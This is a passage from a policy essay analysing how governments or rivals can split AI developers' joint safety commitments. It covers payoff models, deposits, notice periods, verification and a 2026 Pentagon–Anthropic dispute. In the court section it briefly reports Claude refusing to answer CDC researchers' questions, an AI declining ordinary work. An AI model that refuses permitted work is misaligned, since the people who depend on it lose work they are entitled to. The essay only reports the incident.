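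The laggard can easily give up that much. Its chance of winning is 20%, so the race is worth only 0.27 to it, and it would still gain from the agreement after giving up as much as 0.73. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the leader needs 0.44 and the laggard can still give up 0.64. These comparisons assume that both sides measure value in the same units. If the laggard would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, as Aarne and Petrie think is likely, it would give up less than these figures suggest.

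A concession does not have to involve money. A leading state would prefer to keep developing its AI and promise only that the AI will not threaten other states. A laggard would prefer limits or technology sharing that preserve the balance of power. The laggard could concede and accept the leader's terms, but Aarne and Petrie warn that it might later be too far behind to bargain.

Companies can make similar concessions. A and C could win over a technical leader by accepting a common speed limit instead of a cap on capability. This is the most direct way for a coalition to match regulatory relief, because it can relax its own rules without asking a government. But each relaxation gives up some of the safety the commitment was meant to provide.

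Even generous concessions may not be enough for a state that would have to abandon its whole advanced AI programme. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that in that case the leading state might have to share power, for example by giving the other state a say over its most advanced models.

### When members threaten to leave for money

If a coalition pays members that are about to leave, other members have a reason to threaten to leave too. B can even invent an offer from a divider, since A and C may have no way to check.

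The others can ignore B's threat to leave if B's price is 21 and nobody has made it an offer, because B would lose 21 by leaving. A threat is more serious if B can hurt the others without hurting itself much. In one of Aarne and Petrie's designs, AI chips everywhere follow a shared set of rules that expires unless all the approving states sign an update. If they can't agree, the chips lock. One state could refuse to sign until the others made excessive concessions, and it would have little to lose if it had secretly found a way to unlock its own chips.

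Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a single state, or some fraction of the states, extend the existing rules, so that a refusal to sign would no longer shut everything down. But if any one state can extend the rules, it could secretly keep using an old version after everyone has agreed to a stricter one. If two of three states have to approve an extension, two can still make demands of the third.

One answer for payments is to pay only for verified compliance. The backer would pay B in instalments, each after an outside evaluator had confirmed that B had kept the commitment. B would earn nothing just by threatening to leave, and would lose the remaining instalments if it accepted the divider's chips. Paying for membership alone would also reward a developer that stayed in the agreement but cheated. The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) lacks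 this protection. Under its article on sharing benefits, states are to cooperate in good faith to spread the benefits of safe AI worldwide, but the article does not specify who would pay or make the benefits depend on compliance.

B must also trust the backer to keep paying. Dennis and colleagues note that leading states could break their promises to share benefits and leave recipients more vulnerable than before. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests putting valuable resources in escrow, so that whoever breaks the agreement loses them.

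B can keep every rule, pass verification, and still demand a larger payment next year. Offering all members equal terms makes such demands harder to satisfy. If B asks for 5, the backer has to pay A and C 5 as well, so giving in costs 15. This makes the backer's refusal more believable, and B can't use the demand to gain an advantage over A and C.

Equal terms also make it more expensive to match a real offer. A backer with 40 can pay each of the three developers only about 13, while a divider can spend all its money on one. Members can't fund equal cash payments by contributing equal amounts, because each would get its own money back. They need an outside backer or a benefit they can all use at once, such as research.

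### When a bidding war makes everyone worse off

In Groseclose and Snyder's model, only one side ever pays, because the buyers know each other's limits. Real buyers have to guess those limits, and may also overbid. In Fehrler and Schneider's experiment with seven members, the defender sometimes won when the theory predicted it would lose. In 36% of those cases, it had bid more than winning was worth to it.

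Even so, a bidding war in cash mostly moves money from the divider and the backer to the members. A bidding war in chips or exemptions from safety rules is more likely to hurt everyone. If the divider offers B 100,000 accelerators and the coalition answers with 200,000, B may stay, but it will have far more computing power for a race if the commitment later fails. If two governments compete to exempt B from safety rules, the public loses some protection whichever wins.

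Providing chips only in return for verified compliance reduces the danger from them if the coalition can take them back or block forbidden training runs. Offering equal terms could increase that danger, because A and C would also get 200,000 accelerators each. Equal terms are better suited to money, research and market access, which a coalition can give every member without directly enlarging the training runs that members could do after leaving.

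## The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic as a test

In February 2026 the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to drop two limits on the military's use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused. On 27 February the department announced that it would blacklist Anthropic and reached an agreement with OpenAI, whose chief executive had said the day before that his company shared the limits. This is the closest recent case to a government dividing AI developers over a safety rule. But the department rewarded one company and punished another, and the effects of the two need to be separated before the case can serve as evidence.

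### The demand and the two limits

The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on mostly undisputed emails and declarations. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The policy was purely contractual, as Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude.

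In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform, and the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services, which extended the demand to other AI companies.

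Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a separate reason for each limit. He argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, but said that today's models were not reliable enough to power them.

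The department objected to a supplier setting the limits at all. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons and wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later said in a court declaration that Anthropic had expected the department to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that a mission-critical supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

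A commander would reasonably dislike that phone call. But the two limits had been in force for about two years, during which the department praised Claude and granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, from the newsletter thezvi, calls the demand for all lawful use "highly unusual language".

### The deadline of 27 February

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, and threatened it with one of two measures. The department might designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. Or it might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Claude essential to national security, and compel Anthropic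 to supply it without the limits.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. Anthropic said the department's latest contract language had made "virtually no progress" on preventing the two uses, according to Fortune (2026). That evening Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that AI should not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and called these "our main red lines". In the same memo, he said OpenAI would look for a deal to put its models on classified systems, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*.

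At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also said no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The department itself would keep using Claude for up to six months.

### What xAI, OpenAI and Google agreed to

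xAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" a few days earlier. OpenAI accepted the phrase too, but with conditions that, in its view, protect the same limits better than Anthropic's contract did. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes them:

- The models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device itself.
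- OpenAI keeps control of its safety software, including classifiers that can detect forbidden uses.
- OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances follow the work.
- The contract cites surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, so OpenAI says that a later change in the law would not loosen them.

OpenAI's comparison has some merit, since Anthropic could neither observe nor enforce its own limits. The contract's wording is less reassuring. It prohibits the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The original text on surveillance did not mention commercially bought data, which was Amodei's main example. A revision on 2 March added it, and the department affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. The revised text still covers only "intentional"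 or "deliberate" surveillance.

In a memo to his staff that later leaked, Amodei called the reported safeguards "safety theater". He was attacking a competitor that had just won the business his company was losing, but he did identify the main disagreement, which is whether OpenAI's technical controls would work in practice. Outsiders can't check this on a classified system.

Google's position is harder to establish. In April it was close to a classified deal for its Gemini model, according to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. More than 560 employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work, arguing that harmful uses could occur without their knowledge.

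### The designation in court

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March under two different statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in two courts. They reached opposite results.

| | District court, California | Court of appeals, D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
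| Is hostile intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by seeking to make a public example of Anthropic. The appeals court did not dispute her reading of the first statute. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the court found the second statute broader and accepted that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic could not change a deployed model.

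The courts also gave different weight to the same incidents. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms. Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The statement about the operation was a remark by an unnamed executive to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

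On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the petition was still pending. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably grant it, because since 2018 the court had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

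As of December 2026, unless the full court steps in, the department can exclude Claude from its own contracts and order contractors to remove it from work on them, but Lin's injunction still blocks the other designation and the related bans by other agencies. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, in remarks reprinted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is considerably more than the two limits in the court record.

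### Whether there was a coalition to split

None of these companies broke a joint promise, because they had not made one. Anthropic and OpenAI had each announced similar limits, but neither had promised the other that it would refuse a contract. Google had dropped its own ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025.

It is also unclear whether the dispute changed OpenAI's decision, which it must have done for this to count as a split. ChatGPT was already on the military's unclassified systems, and the talks about classified work sped up during the dispute, so OpenAI might have signed eventually without it. OpenAI also says it kept all its limits.

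The department may not have been trying to divide the companies either. It needed a supplier that would accept its terms, and it would have had the same reason to approach OpenAI if Anthropic had never existed.

The dispute was over limits on how Claude is used, which a company can keep by itself more easily than a limit on how fast it develops AI. If OpenAI permits more military uses, Anthropic loses a customer, but its limits still apply to Claude. A developer that abandons a pacing agreement, by contrast, gives its rivals a strong reason to follow. Anthropic's refusal to give in is therefore weak evidence that a developer would hold out alone on pacing.

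### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking both companies' leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the department's demands. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) quotes their view that the department was using the negotiations to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". They wrote that this strategy works only "if none of us know where the others stand".

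By the evening of 26 February, more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed the open letter. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later counted over 450 signatories, almost 400 of them from Google. About half of the signatories gave their names. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* put the total at almost a thousand after the designation. That is roughly half a percent of the two companies' combined workforce. The Decoder reported that more than 100 people who work on AI at Google sent its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, a separate letter asking for the same limits.

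The letter's argument is about common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose a government asks developers A, B and C to drop a limit. The payoffs are again invented and in billions of dollars. Each developer gets 10 if all three refuse, because the limit survives and the government has to deal with them anyway. A developer that accepts gets 6 whatever the others do. A developer that refuses while another accepts gets nothing, because it loses the contract and the limit fails.

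All three would prefer to refuse together. But B should refuse only if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that A and C will both refuse. If B thinks each of them has an independent 70% chance of refusing, the chance that both refuse is 49%, so B accepts. At 80% each, the chance is 64%, so B refuses.

A private assurance from A may not be enough. B also has to believe that A expects B to refuse, because A may give in if it doesn't expect this. A public letter can help because every reader knows that the others can read it too. The signatories seem to have understood this, since the next sentence of the letter, quoted by Reece (2026), says it is meant to create "shared understanding and solidarity".

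The claim that division works only when nobody knows the others' position is too strong, though. Three things limit it here:

- The letter revealed what some employees wanted, and the decision belonged to their executives. Altman's memo was a better signal, but it announced the limits and the search for a deal together. The companies could learn that they shared a principle without learning whether either would refuse a contract.
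- Knowledge can also make a coalition collapse faster. xAI had already accepted, and in the example B should accept as soon as it knows that C has.
- If accepting pays better whatever the others do, as with Dal Bó's pivotal offers, knowing where they stand does not help at all.

### What each firm stood to gain or lose

| Company | Reward available | Punishment threatened | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
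| Anthropic | Keeping an agreement worth up to $200 million | A ban across government and its contractors, or compulsion | Refused |
| OpenAI | Classified work, as Anthropic was losing it | None reported | Accepted, with conditions |
| xAI | Classified work | None reported | Accepted |
| Google | Classified work | None reported | Reportedly close to a deal in April |

The Pentagon agreement offered Anthropic a small reward, at most $100 million a year, or about a third of one percent of the revenue it was earning by May. Amodei said in his statement that Anthropic had already given up several hundred million dollars by refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is probably more than the whole Pentagon agreement was worth.

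The punishment was much larger. Anthropic told the court that the full restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. It refused anyway, so it either valued the limits very highly or doubted that the government could make the punishment last. It may also have expected to gain from refusing, for example by keeping the loyalty of staff who cared about the limits.

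Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, so the dispute did not ruin it. But on 26 March, less than a month after Hegseth announced the restrictions, Lin suspended the ones she was reviewing, so we can't tell how much the full ban would have hurt the company.

The line between reward and punishment depends on what Anthropic was entitled to expect. The department may choose its suppliers, as Lin accepted, so ending the agreement only withdrew a benefit. Forbidding other companies to deal with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military, took away business the department had never provided and left Anthropic worse off than if it had never sold anything to the government.

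The punishment may have influenced the other companies too, since they saw what happened to a supplier that refused. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment.

### Whether any firm was pivotal

The department needed only one capable supplier, so the limits could hold across the industry only if every capable developer refused. By the pivotal-member test, a commitment that depends on every member is the easiest kind to break.

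xAI's acceptance was not quite enough, because officials and others did not see its Grok model as a full replacement for Claude, the first model integrated into the military's most sensitive work. OpenAI's mattered more. Once it had signed, Google could no longer deny the department a capable alternative by refusing. This may also explain why OpenAI obtained conditions that xAI did not report, since the department had most need of a new supplier on the day it dropped the old one.

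Anthropic was hard to replace in the short term. The department gave itself six months to remove Claude and, according to CNBC, used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. But the department could tolerate depending temporarily on a supplier it had decided to leave.

### Whether the threats and offers were believed

Because a threat works only if giving in ends it, the pressure on B depends on two probabilities:

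Pressure = loss × (chance of punishment if B refuses − chance if B agrees)

If the loss is $3 billion, B is 90% sure that refusing will cause it, and agreeing would make B completely safe, the threat is worth $2.7 billion to the divider. If B instead thinks there is a 40% chance of punishment even after it agrees, the threat is worth only $1.5 billion.

Anthropic had reasons to doubt that the department would carry out its threats and that the courts would uphold them. Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security. But Hegseth had presented them as alternatives, so he could still have carried out either one. The contradiction hurt the government more in court, where Lin cited it as a sign that the government did not really fear sabotage. If Anthropic foresaw this, it was only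 partly right about the courts, and it underestimated the department's determination in February.

It is also uncertain whether agreeing would have protected Anthropic. The government later told Lin that Anthropic could secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. She took this as a concession that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have been enough. But Michael was apparently still prepared to make a deal on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, when he emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote "I think we are very close here".

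The threat should now frighten other suppliers more than it frightened Anthropic, because Hegseth carried it out and, under the appeals court's reading, the government needs no evidence of bad intent to do it again. Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition that this gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A successful rehearing could take much of that power away.

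OpenAI received its benefit as the work went on, so it had to trust the department less. It runs the models itself and can end the contract if the department breaks the terms, so it does not depend entirely on promises about future conduct. But OpenAI might not be willing to withdraw during a war, particularly after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

### Whether anyone could match them

Other developers could easily have replaced the $100 million a year, but Anthropic did not lack money. OpenAI and Google could have helped most by refusing too, but that would have meant giving up a contract to help a competitor. OpenAI offered help that required less sacrifice, telling the government that it opposed the designation and asking it to offer every lab the same terms. Equal terms would have meant the benefit was no longer selective. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting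 Anthropic in the appeals court.

Anthropic also had something to offer. In April it gave government partners access to Mythos, a model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. Amodei held talks at the White House that the order describes as "productive and constructive". Michael treated Mythos as separate from the dispute, calling it "a separate national security moment" in May, and the department did not drop the designation.

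Only the courts could undo the punishment, and they undid part of it. Lin's March injunction restored Anthropic's earlier legal position, though it expressly did not require the department to use Claude. The appeals court was less sympathetic to the company's losses and refused in April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military procurement in wartime.

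## Writing a commitment that is hard to split

When the Pentagon made its demands in 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI had made no promises to one another. A written commitment could have obliged each to refuse, and its wording would have affected how much a divider had to offer and how soon the others found out. Each drafting choice below makes some step of a wedge strategy harder, but also requires the members to give something up. The invented payoffs are still $100 billion each if all three developers stay, $115 billion for one that leaves alone, and $70 billion each in a race. B's price is $21 billion if A and C take a fifth of the period to follow.

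### The participation threshold

The threshold, the number of members who must keep the commitment for it to bind, determines how many a divider has to detach. If one is enough, the divider must buy all three members. The earlier cost estimates favour a low threshold for this reason, but they assumed that a developer outside a surviving commitment earns no more than the members do. With the payoffs above, B would earn 115 by leaving while A and C earned 80, so B would leave without being paid. If all three must stay, B's departure frees A and C to race. The divider must then pay B 21 to leave, but it needs only one departure.

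A low threshold therefore suits a promise that members can keep alone without losing much, such as an audit, while a limit on speed needs a high threshold.

A rule that counts members equally also lets a laggard end the commitment by leaving. Drafters could instead weight members by their share of computing power, so that only departures that raise the danger could end it. This would make the largest developer pivotal and require members to reveal how much computing power they have. Any precise threshold also helps a divider make pivotal offers, because everyone can tell which departure was decisive.

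### Disclosure of outside offers

A and C can't make a counter-offer until they know someone has approached B. A disclosure clause could require each member to report, within a few days, any outside benefit that depends on its conduct under the commitment. This would also make it harder for B to invent an offer and demand money to stay. The clause should also cover large chip contracts that have no conditions, since B may leave if a cap keeps it from fully using the chips.

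Rivals that see one another's contracts learn about costs and plans, which creates antitrust risk. Members could instead report to an outside evaluator, who would tell the others only what they need to know. Disclosure can also help a divider, because low plain offers work best when every member knows what the others have been offered. If the divider is a government, it may be able to classify the offer and forbid B from mentioning it.

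### Equal terms

An equal-terms clause makes it harder to favour one member. If three members promise to share equally anything they receive for leaving, a divider has to give B 63 for B to keep 21. The duty to share must continue after B leaves, or B could keep everything.

The clause works best against offers of scarce chips. It works less well against regulatory waivers, because a government that waives a rule for B can often easily do the same for A and C, and against immunity from prosecution, which B can't share. The clause also reduces members' reward for negotiating well with suppliers. If members agree on which terms to accept, antitrust plaintiffs can challenge that agreement too.

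### Forfeitable deposits

Suppose A, B and C each leave $10 billion with an outside holder and lose it if they break the commitment. Members that stay get their money back, so staying is still worth 100. Leaving was worth 79 and is now worth 69:

Price with a deposit = 100 − (79 − 10) = 31

The deposit raises B's price by 10 whatever A and C do. But if A and C never react, B gets 115 − 10 = 105 by leaving, which is still more than the 100 it gets by staying. The deposit must exceed 15 to keep B in when B expects no reaction.

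*Preplay Losing Contracts* (Fligler, 2026) studies this kind of arrangement for any number of players. Before the game, the players sign a contract under which anyone who fails to cooperate gives up a fixed amount that nobody else receives. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, yet any two players are better off if both cooperate than if both defect. The payoffs of A, B and C fit this definition. Fligler sets each forfeit just above the most a player could gain by defecting (15 here) and proves that every player then does best by cooperating.

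He also asks whether a group could gain by leaving together and sharing the proceeds. In this type of game, no group can if the forfeits are destroyed. He finds that groups may still gain in two other situations:

- **Another player receives the forfeit.** Suppose leaving alone were worth 125, so the deposit has to be 26, and B's deposit goes to A. If B leaves, it ends up with 99 and A with 80 + 26 = 106. A can then pay B 4 for leaving, which gives them 102 and 103, while C is left with 80.
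- **Leaving pays only in a group.** In one of Fligler's examples, which is not a prisoner's dilemma, three players get 8 each by cooperating. A player that defects alone gets 3, but two that defect together get 11 each. His formula sets the forfeit at 2, so the pair still gets 9 each. Two developers might be in this position if they could pool their chips for a run that neither could do alone. A forfeit above 3 would stop the pair, so drafters should also consider what a group could gain.

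Fligler finds that if the contract takes effect only when everyone signs, signing is each developer's best choice whatever the others do, because nobody can stay out and benefit from the others' restraint. But this rule lets a divider block the contract by paying one developer not to sign, which would cost just over 30 with these payoffs.

Fligler's model has no outside payer, but a real divider could refund B's deposit as part of its offer. A deposit therefore makes leaving more expensive but cannot rule it out. An outside body must also collect the forfeited deposits or make sure they are destroyed. If that body is a government that wants to split the coalition, it could return B's money instead.

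Exceptions for hardship create another weakness. Fligler has a version that reduces a forfeit if paying it would leave a player worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Under that version, A, B and C would forfeit nothing if all three left, since each would already be down to 70. A divider could then promise to cover any lost deposits and still break a two-of-three commitment with pivotal offers for 3 in total, whereas it would have to pay 33 if members lost their deposits regardless. An exception for members whose government orders them to break the commitment is also risky, because B could ask its government for the order.

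Deposits also tie up money. At an interest rate of 5%, each would cost its owner half a billion dollars a year, which a small developer might not be able to afford.

### Automatic release of the other members

B's price falls from 21 to 3 if it thinks there is only a 50% chance that A and C will follow. A clause that frees A and C as soon as B leaves makes them more likely to follow, and to do so faster, because they don't have to renegotiate first. If they took a tenth of the period to follow instead of a fifth, B's price would rise from 21 to 25.5.

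The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, had a clause of this kind. According to Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the treaty would end for everyone within two years if any party gave notice, and Japan eventually did.

The drawback is that one successful split, or one false accusation, can start a race among all the members. A narrower clause would let A and C go only as far as B has gone, for example by training models as large as B's but no larger. The release could also end when B returns to the commitment. But if B can return easily, a smaller benefit is enough to persuade it to leave, because it risks only a short race.

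### Exit notice and conditions

A notice period shortens B's head start and gives the others time to make a counter-offer. Suppose the commitment lasts five years, and A and C need one year to follow. If B must give four months' notice and the others start preparing immediately, B's head start falls to eight months and its price rises from 21 to 24.

Four months is also the notice period that Finke recommends for an international cap on the computing power used in training. His exit terms have three parts:

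- The agreement lasts five years, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the cap.
- If the parties can't agree on those conditions, they can extend the agreement by two years or end it.
- A state can leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

Finke chose this period for a different reason. If a state outside the agreement got enough chips to match the signatories, they would need to be able to respond before it finished its data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. A member worried about an outsider therefore wants a short notice period, while the members it would leave behind by withdrawing want a long one. Finke would not include a withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of catching up.

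Finke expects states to be more likely to violate the agreement if they have too little freedom to leave it. The term "extraordinary events" can also cause disputes. Finke notes that many states do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has a similar clause. An AI agreement could at least specify that an outside offer does not count as an extraordinary event.

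### Outside evaluators and Gan's clock

Notice periods do not help against a member that leaves secretly. Embedded evaluators can shorten the delay before other members detect a departure. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that delay makes leaving more attractive. Evaluators can also catch a member that takes a divider's chips and stays in the commitment in name only. But members have to pay for the monitoring and let outsiders see their trade secrets.

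In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models how much monitoring an agreement needs and when it becomes too expensive. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind it both stop research on more capable AI but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes at the start of the pause, it takes 12 months to reach the level where the leader stopped. It takes longer than six months because 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's ideas, and it has less to learn from them as the gap closes.

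Computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later can move faster. One that starts a year into the pause catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts two years in catches up in 5.7 months. The visible gap between the countries stays the same, but the leader has less time to discover a secret advance and respond.

Gan gives each country illustrative payoffs of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for a secret advance that goes unanswered, and 1.0 for an open race. If inspectors discover the advance in time, the other country resumes too and both end up in a race. The agreement can hold only if monitoring meets two conditions:

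- **It must deter cheating.** If inspectors would find a secret advance at a rate of m per month and the other country has w months to respond, m must be at least 0.383 ÷ w. The 0.383 is the natural logarithm of (3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0).
- **It must be affordable.** Monitoring costs each country 27m, and the agreement is worth 1.5 more than a race, so m can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056.

Both conditions can hold only if a country has at least 6.9 months to respond. The follower's catch-up time falls below that after month 18.9. From then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth.

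These are model results, and each row after the first makes a single change to the example.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting after a finding takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
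| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

Matched safety research helps because it makes restraint safer, and so more valuable, while leaving the catch-up time unchanged.

Gan's model doesn't include a divider, but one is easy to add. Suppose an outsider promises the follower a benefit worth 0.3, a fifth of what the follower gains from the agreement, for a successful secret advance. The follower then has more reason to cheat, so the leader needs at least 9.2 months to respond, and the agreement can hold only until about month 10.

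The exact months depend heavily on the chosen payoffs. Gan also replaces his chosen risks with those from the scenario the model is based on, in which racing immediately carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. The agreement then holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to respond isn't believable.

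The general warning depends less on these numbers. If members can keep accumulating chips during a pause, they have less and less time to respond to a breach. Drafters could plan for stricter monitoring in later years, or have the commitment limit the growth of computing power too. The leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so their evaluators would have to find a breach quickly.

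### States outside the agreement

States that never joined an agreement can offer its members chips or a place to train AI models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that is meant to prevent this. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that someone else might catch up in a couple of years if both countries paused.

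Under the draft treaty, only members may own or operate AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. States outside the treaty would face export controls and sanctions, and members could eventually act to disrupt a dangerous project. Scher and colleagues would also encourage states to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure.

A state that left would therefore lose its supply of chips, and a divider would have to replace that supply as well as compensate the state for leaving. The proposal also bans, outside monitored facilities, groups of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025), so a secret gift of chips would break the rules before the recipient trained anything with them.

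These measures give much less protection if the United States or China leaves, because the treaty depends on both to enforce it. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that governments could misuse the monitoring for authoritarian purposes, and that the political will for such a treaty did not yet exist.

### Turning the pledge into law

If the law forbids a training run that B has promised not to do, a divider who wants B to give up that promise would also have to compensate B for the legal penalty and the risk that a regulator would shut the project down. A statute can spare developers the antitrust risk of agreeing on limits among themselves.

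The penalty must be large enough to be a deterrent. For a provider of general-purpose AI models with revenue of $30 billion, the largest fine under the EU's AI Act would be $0.9 billion, less than a tenth of the deposit in the earlier example. The threat of an order to withdraw a model would probably deter B more.

Once there is a law, a divider can try to persuade the government to exempt B. The law should therefore make every exemption apply to all developers at once. But rules without individual waivers are inflexible, and legislators may be slow to update technical limits. A national law also leaves foreign rivals free to continue.

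### Signs that a member is being detached

B may still hide a private offer. The other members can watch for changes in its behaviour, but these usually have ordinary explanations too.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Check that would help tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| B asks for new exceptions | The rule is unclear or technically impossible to follow | Offer the same exception to everyone, and ask an evaluator to test the technical claim |
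| B submits reports late | Its staff are overloaded or its systems have changed | See whether its other regulatory reports are late, and inspect the original records |
| B holds separate talks with a government or supplier | It is seeking ordinary business | Let an evaluator read the draft terms for conditions about the commitment |
| B gets chips or licences that it hasn't explained | It ordered early or paid more | Compare the terms with those of other buyers, count the chips and check how B uses them |

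Anthropic's weaker pause pledge, its sudden gain of computing power from SpaceX, and SpaceXAI's attempt to separate its lawsuit all resemble these signs, but none is known to have involved a payment to leave a safety commitment.

A single sign is therefore weak evidence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a divider is detaching B, and that members being detached report late 60% of the time, compared with 20% for others. A late report raises the chance from 5% to about 14%. That might justify an inspection, but taking B's deposit on this evidence would be unfair.

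*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes checks that could help. Inspectors could begin counting chips immediately if members gave them access to their data centres. A data centre could also record what its chips do and show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. For example, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If a forbidden run needs 10 million, B has to account for more than 62 million. Interviews and whistleblowers could help check many of B's other explanations. Most of the methods in the paper still needed years of development when it was written.

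### Keeping a way out of a bad commitment

The main objection to these clauses is that they would protect a price cartel or a mistaken safety rule just as well. Leniency programmes break cartels by rewarding the first member to confess, and a large enough deposit could cancel that reward. If later research showed that a limit on training was pointless, the clauses would make it harder for developers to abandon the limit.

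One way to reduce this harm is to make the commitment easy to end for everyone at once but hard for one member to leave. If an outside reviewer releases A, B and C on the same day, nobody gets a head start. A court or competition authority could examine whether the limits go further than the safety evidence supports, and whether they mainly keep out smaller rivals. Members should be able to report illegal conduct or obey a court order without losing their deposits. If the government is likely to try to split the group, the review should be independent of it.

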